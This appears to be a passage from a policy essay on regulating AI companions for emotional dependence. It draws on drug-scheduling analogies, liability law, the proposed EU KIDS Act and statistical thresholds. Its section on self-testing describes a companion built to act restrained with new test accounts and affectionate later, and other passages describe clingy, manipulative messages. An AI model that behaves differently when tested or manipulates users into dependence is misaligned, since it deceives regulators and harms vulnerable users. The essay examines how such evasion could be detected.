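| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Liking, effort and unplanned use, compared with other products |
| Scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect | Experiments on what each feature does to users |
| Current scientific knowledge about the substance | Knowledge of the model and the product around it |
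| History and current pattern of abuse | Usage logs and complaints |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many people use it compulsively, for how long and at what cost |
| Risk to public health | Lost sleep, isolation and mental health crises |
| Psychic or physiological dependence liability | Results of a planned break |
| Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | Perhaps a toolkit for building companions |

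The Act doesn't assign weights to these factors or set a passing score, and medical use can outweigh laboratory findings. GHB, a sedative that people take at parties and criminals have used to drug victims, is in Schedule I. But its sodium salt, sodium oxybate, is in Schedule III when sold as an approved narcolepsy medicine. Because the active molecule is the same, a human abuse potential (HAP) study couldn't account for the difference.

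Solriamfetol, a drug for excessive sleepiness, is an example of how officials combine the evidence. In the trial by Carter and colleagues, its peak liking scores fell between those of placebo and the larger dose of phentermine, which was already in Schedule IV and so gave officials a reference point. Solriamfetol also acts on dopamine, as many stimulants do. But patients who stopped abruptly after at least six months showed no consistent pattern of withdrawal. The FDA approved the drug in March 2019, and the DEA put it in Schedule IV that June.

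Officials scheduled solriamfetol even though it showed no withdrawal, and they put it in a less restrictive schedule than oxycodone, which is in Schedule II, despite its high peak scores. They could decide where it belonged because they had already scheduled dozens of other drugs. A regulator of AI companions would start without such a ranking, so it would have to rank a few well-known products by judgment before it could compare new ones with them.

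### Pre-market approval, recall and a test of impact

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, argued for a similar system for companions in a May 2026 policy brief for Brookings. She sorts the harms into three layers: missing safeguards, which can let a companion encourage suicide; design that fosters dependence; and the loss of social skills. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion has working safeguards, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

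American regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may therefore need the FDA's permission, while a companion with a larger effect on its users' mental health needs none. Bernstein would base the decision on the product's impact on health instead. This would also cover general assistants that people use as companions. But while a regulator can read a product's intended purpose on its label, it can't know the impact until someone has measured it, so it would need a simpler rule for deciding which products to test, such as one based on the number of people who use them for emotional support.

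Bernstein considers recall a more urgent tool than approval, which can't deal with companions already on sale. Most recalls of drugs and cars are voluntary, but companies know that an agency can force one. Carmakers now carry out some recalls through software updates, and a companion's provider could remove a harmful feature the same way. The agency could be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body. Companies would have to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a companion, which Bernstein says they already track for their own purposes. If a foreign company refused to comply, the government could have Apple and Google remove its app from their American stores.

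Bernstein also argues that bills to ban companions for minors amount to recalls, because a redesigned product could return. She points out that over a third of drug applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But the comparison works only if the law specifies what companies must fix. After a car recall, the maker knows which part failed and how to show that the new one works, whereas a ban without a test gives a companion's maker no comparable way to return its product to the market.

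Bernstein's brief proposes no test or threshold that would fill this gap. Of her three requirements, the one on displacement of human relationships would be the hardest to assess before launch, since displacement may take a year to appear. Remote recall also risks distressing users, because it could remove a companion's personality overnight, roughly as Replika did in 2023. Bernstein cites users' distress at such changes as a reason to act before more people become attached. That is a fair argument for speed, but people who already have companions would still need notice and perhaps a gradual change.

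### Product liability

Courts can also impose standards after someone has suffered harm. The legal scholar Michal Gordon-Tapiero has argued for applying product liability to AI companions. In American law, a product can be defective because of its design or because its maker failed to warn of a danger. In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

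Dependence testing could supply evidence of a safer alternative design. If researchers compared Wren, a hypothetical AI companion, with and without its evening message, and only the version with the message led to unplanned late-night use, the version without it would be that alternative. A jury could then weigh the lost sleep against any benefit of the message.

Juries have begun to accept arguments of this kind. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction trial, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor. Bernstein attributes the verdict to defective design rather than speech. Liability also protects adults and covers products that a legislature did not list. But claimants have to show that the product caused their own harm, which is difficult when a depressed person uses a companion heavily and then gets worse. A smaller harm, such as losing an hour's sleep a night,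 rarely justifies a lawsuit, even if a million people suffer it.

Liability may also discourage testing, because a company that tests for dependence and finds it has produced evidence that the next claimant can use. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing, so liability works better alongside a testing rule than in place of one.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

In April, Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argued that the EU's existing rules were insufficient and made three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, although its AI, platform and data protection laws might cover parts of them.

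The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* followed on 17 September 2026. It covers social media, games, app stores and chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out what Article 14 would require from companions and general chatbots that minors can use:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
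- By default, a chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game may not switch itself on or appear prominently, and minors must be able to opt out easily.

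According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), these duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is an adult. The authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce them. For social media and video platforms, a separate article names designs that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and penalties for not returning. The main rule for companions instead concerns the result of the design, so it is more flexible but requires much more proof.

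Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said chatbots could no longer act as human friends to minors. Roeingh reads Article 14 more narrowly, as prohibiting only relationship simulation likely to create dependency, not companionship or emotional engagement. On that reading, a companion could comfort a 15-year-old after an argument, provided it didn't also present itself as irreplaceable.

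The memory rule shows how hard it is to regulate one feature in isolation. The Commission reasons that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But memory can also protect a child, and Roeingh gives the example of one who disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before. The safety exception covers that case, but a provider can use it only by keeping at least some of the information that the rule is meant to stop it from using. Inspectors would need to check both whether the chatbot remembers information and how it uses it.

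As of early December 2026, the proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and member state governments still have to agree on a text, and they may change Article 14. The plan has already changed. Two days before publication, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) described restrictions on chatbots for under-15s, but the published version applies its age tiers only to social media and video platforms.

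### Putting numbers on "likely"

The phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" doesn't define dependency or set a threshold for "likely". Suppose a companion makes one child in a thousand dependent. Any particular child is very unlikely to become dependent, but if 10,000 children use it, about ten will, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000. Whether the design is "likely" to create dependency depends on whether the law refers to the risk for each child or for all of them together.

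A regulator could turn the phrase into a measurable standard in at least three ways. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Test | Possible threshold |
|---|---|
| Unplanned conversations per evening | Less than 1 more than with a plain assistant |
| Share of users who want more while liking less | Less than 5 percentage points above the share with a plain assistant |
| Share who ask for access back during a two-week break | Less than 5 percentage points above the share with a plain assistant |

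As in a HAP study, the company would have to show that the difference is below the margin, allowing for chance. In the earlier example, volunteers had 3.0 unplanned conversations with Wren on Tuesday evening and 0.2 with the plain assistant, a difference of 2.8, so Wren clearly fails. Suppose a redesign cuts the difference to 0.3, with a standard error of 0.4. The upper limit at the one-sided 5% level is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.4, or about 0.96, so the new version just passes. This test is probably the best of the three, because it compares people's behaviour with their own plans.

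The second test can't use a fixed maximum such as 10%. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, roughly 21% of people with the colder versions wanted more and liked less by the researchers' definition, so even a cold chatbot would fail. The figure for the warm versions was about 26%, which would be right at the limit if the rule allowed a margin of 5 points over the comparison group. If a companion were in fact no worse than the assistant, its maker would need about 820 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that it was within that margin. A large company could afford a trial of that size. The regulator should also require a minimum size of change, so that trivial shifts in wanting or liking don't count.

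The third test is closest to the ordinary meaning of dependence, but it penalises a companion for being missed. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing only people who already want to cut down. If 60% of people trying to leave the plain assistant were still away from it after a month, but only 35% of those trying to leave Wren were, the regulator would have reason to investigate and ask Wren's maker for an explanation. The difference wouldn't prove that Wren was at fault, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

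A regulator must also decide how many of the three tests a companion has to pass. If the results are independent and a harmless companion has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all three is about 51%. If passing one test is enough, a harmful product with a 5% chance of passing each has about a 14% chance of passing at least one. Drug officials avoid this problem by weighing the results together. A companion regulator could do the same, or make the consequences depend on the number of failures. One failure might lead to limits on unprompted messages and closer monitoring, and three to refusal of approval.

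The KIDS Act would protect minors, but most of these studies would have to exclude them. Testers could recruit people aged 18 to 20 instead. After release, a provider could also randomly switch off one feature for half of its younger users and compare the two groups. This experiment is much easier to defend because it exposes nobody to anything new.

### Ten million users and a small vulnerable group

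Even a well-chosen threshold can miss harm if it applies only to the average user. Suppose Wren has ten million users and its maker adds two features. The first is an evening message that slightly raises every user's risk of compulsive use. The second is a mode in which Wren tells people how much it missed them, which has no effect on most users but greatly raises the risk for 100,000 who have recently lost a partner.

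| | Evening message | "I missed you" mode |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Compulsive use without the feature | 1.0% | 10% |
| Compulsive use with the feature | 1.1% | 18% |
| Additional cases | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Additional cases per 1,000 people affected | 1 | 80 |
| Increase across all users | 0.10 points | 0.08 points |

The message harms more people, but the mode adds 80 times as much risk for each bereaved user. Both features would easily pass a rule that allowed an increase of up to half a percentage point across all users.

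The two effects also need different studies. Researchers would need about 326,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of the message, so only an experiment on the live service would be large enough. A trial of about 580 bereaved people would detect the effect of the mode, but a trial of 2,000 ordinary users would not, because only about 20 would be bereaved.

A regulator needs two limits, one on total harm and one on the risk to any group it has reason to worry about. It should name those groups before the trial. If researchers test 20 groups afterwards, and the feature affects none of them, they still have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant effect.

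The remedies differ too. Turning the evening message off by default would inconvenience each user very little and might prevent most of the 10,000 cases. To protect bereaved users from the mode, the maker would have to identify them by asking people or analysing their conversations, and many users would object to the analysis. The mode could instead be off for everyone until they choose it, with a plain warning, though some of the people most at risk would probably choose it anyway.

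### Companions that change after approval

A regulator may approve one version of Wren in March and find a different one on sale in June. Bernstein expects this because AI systems change, as do the commercial pressures on their makers, so she proposes monitoring the product for as long as it is in use. Most companions change mainly when their providers update them, which makes monitoring easier because the provider knows the date of each update and can keep the old version for comparison.

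Drug regulation offers a precedent for partial retesting. When a company proposes a new strength, form, route of administration, patient group or use for an already scheduled drug, the FDA may ask for a modified assessment instead of a full one. Adding a voice mode to an AI companion resembles a new route of administration, since the same model reaches the user in a different and possibly more powerful way. A regulator could decide in advance how much testing such changes require.

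| Change to the companion | Retest |
|---|---|
| Minor update | Automated benchmark |
| New model or rewritten instructions | Benchmark, then a study of liking and effort if the scores shift |
| Voice, animated face or new unprompted messages | Study of liking and effort |
| Major redesign or opening to minors | Full trial lasting about 12 weeks |

Regulators should compare each update with the last version that passed a full trial. If they compared it only with the previous week's version, the rate of clingy goodbyes could rise by one percentage point a week for 30 weeks without triggering an alarm. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. With weekly updates and a 5% false alarm rate per test, a companion that never got worse would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Running the benchmark again after each alarm would identify most of the false ones before anyone ordered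 a study.

Generic drugs usually go into the same schedule as the original. But apps built on the same model shouldn't automatically share a test result, because a few lines of instructions can make that model act as a tax adviser or a jealous boyfriend.

### Adaptive behaviour and general assistants

Companions also behave differently with different users. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and encourages them to come back. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over several months they may lead the child to rely on the companion. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A tester who opened a new account and sent 20 messages would see almost none of this.

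Testers can get closer to real use by loading a companion with several months of invented history, and by using different histories: a contented student, a widower, a teenager who has fallen out with her friends. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because the average can hide a problem. A companion that pressures the teenager to stay in 40% of her goodbyes, and the other two in 2% of theirs, averages under 15%. No set of invented users will cover everyone, so the provider would still have to monitor how real users are affected.

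Regulators also have to decide whether the thresholds should cover general assistants. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, which found that 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it. The KIDS Act applies the same duties to companions and general chatbots, so a provider gains little by calling its product an assistant.

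Thresholds based on comparison with a plain assistant are harder to set because the product under test may itself be an assistant. If the regulator updated the comparison as the market changed, and every assistant became warmer, each new one would look normal. The regulator should instead keep a fixed reference version, with the affection and personal stories removed, and test ordinary assistants on emotional conversations rather than spreadsheet tasks. The number of users also matters. If 2% of an assistant's 500 million users confide in it, that is ten million people, more than most companion apps have.

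### Weighing the benefits

A lonely person may have good reason to accept some risk of dependence. Bernstein acknowledges research in which 3% of participants said Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide, though without a comparison group such reports can't show whether those thoughts would have stopped anyway. She believes companions may relieve loneliness briefly and worsen it over time. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and asks for safeguards that target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools.

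Regulators could take a companion's benefits into account without exempting it from restrictions, as they do in drug scheduling. Accepted medical use moves a drug out of Schedule I, but the drug still carries restrictions that match its risks. A companion's maker could qualify for lighter rules by showing in a randomised trial that lonely users were less lonely after, say, six months. A good mood straight after a conversation shouldn't count, since almost any pleasant product could produce one. This would be a demanding requirement, which the chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues would not have met after a month.

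Suppose that Wren's "I missed you" mode gives 30,000 of the 100,000 bereaved users lasting relief and makes 8,000 use it compulsively. The mode helps more people than it harms, but 8,000 people losing their jobs or their remaining friends may matter more than 30,000 feeling somewhat better. The regulator should compare the mode with a version of Wren without it, which might help almost as many people, rather than with having no companion. A doctor can decide which patients should take the risk of a drug, but nobody does this for a companion, which is a reason to demand a wider margin of safety.

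### Companies that test their own products

Drug companies also pay for most of the studies of their own drugs, but they have to fix their margins in advance and give the FDA the primary data. The same rules could apply to makers of AI companions. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the act but says that its protections for children should be independently verified.

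Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A companion's maker could also cheat by making the companion restrained with new accounts, which testers tend to use, and affectionate after a month. Inspectors could counter this by running ordinary paid accounts for several months and comparing the companion's behaviour on them with that of the version in the company's study.

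The KIDS Act's exemption for small enterprises is a larger gap. The EU usually defines these as having fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company of that size can rent a model and serve millions of users, and the risk to those users doesn't depend on how many people the company employs. An exemption based on the number of young users would make more sense.

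### Free speech in the United States

An American threshold would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Bernstein expects her framework to survive, arguing that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech, and that flattery, human-like behaviour and other ways of keeping users engaged are product functions rather than expression. Even if some protection applied, she says, courts would use intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient standard for rules that don't depend on the content of speech.

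The case law is weaker than this suggests. The ruling she cites, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, came from a trial court at an early stage, and the judge merely declined to decide at that point that the output was speech. The social media verdict came from a single jury and doesn't bind other courts. Some of the rules also plainly regulate content. A limit on notifications applies regardless of what they say, but an inspector would have to read the companion's messages to enforce a ban on expressing sadness at a goodbye.

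If a court treated such a ban as a restriction on content, the outcome could depend on the quality of the evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. A legislature that relied on surveys linking companion use to loneliness would have the same weakness. Randomised comparisons of a companion with and without one feature would give it a much stronger case and help it write a narrower rule.
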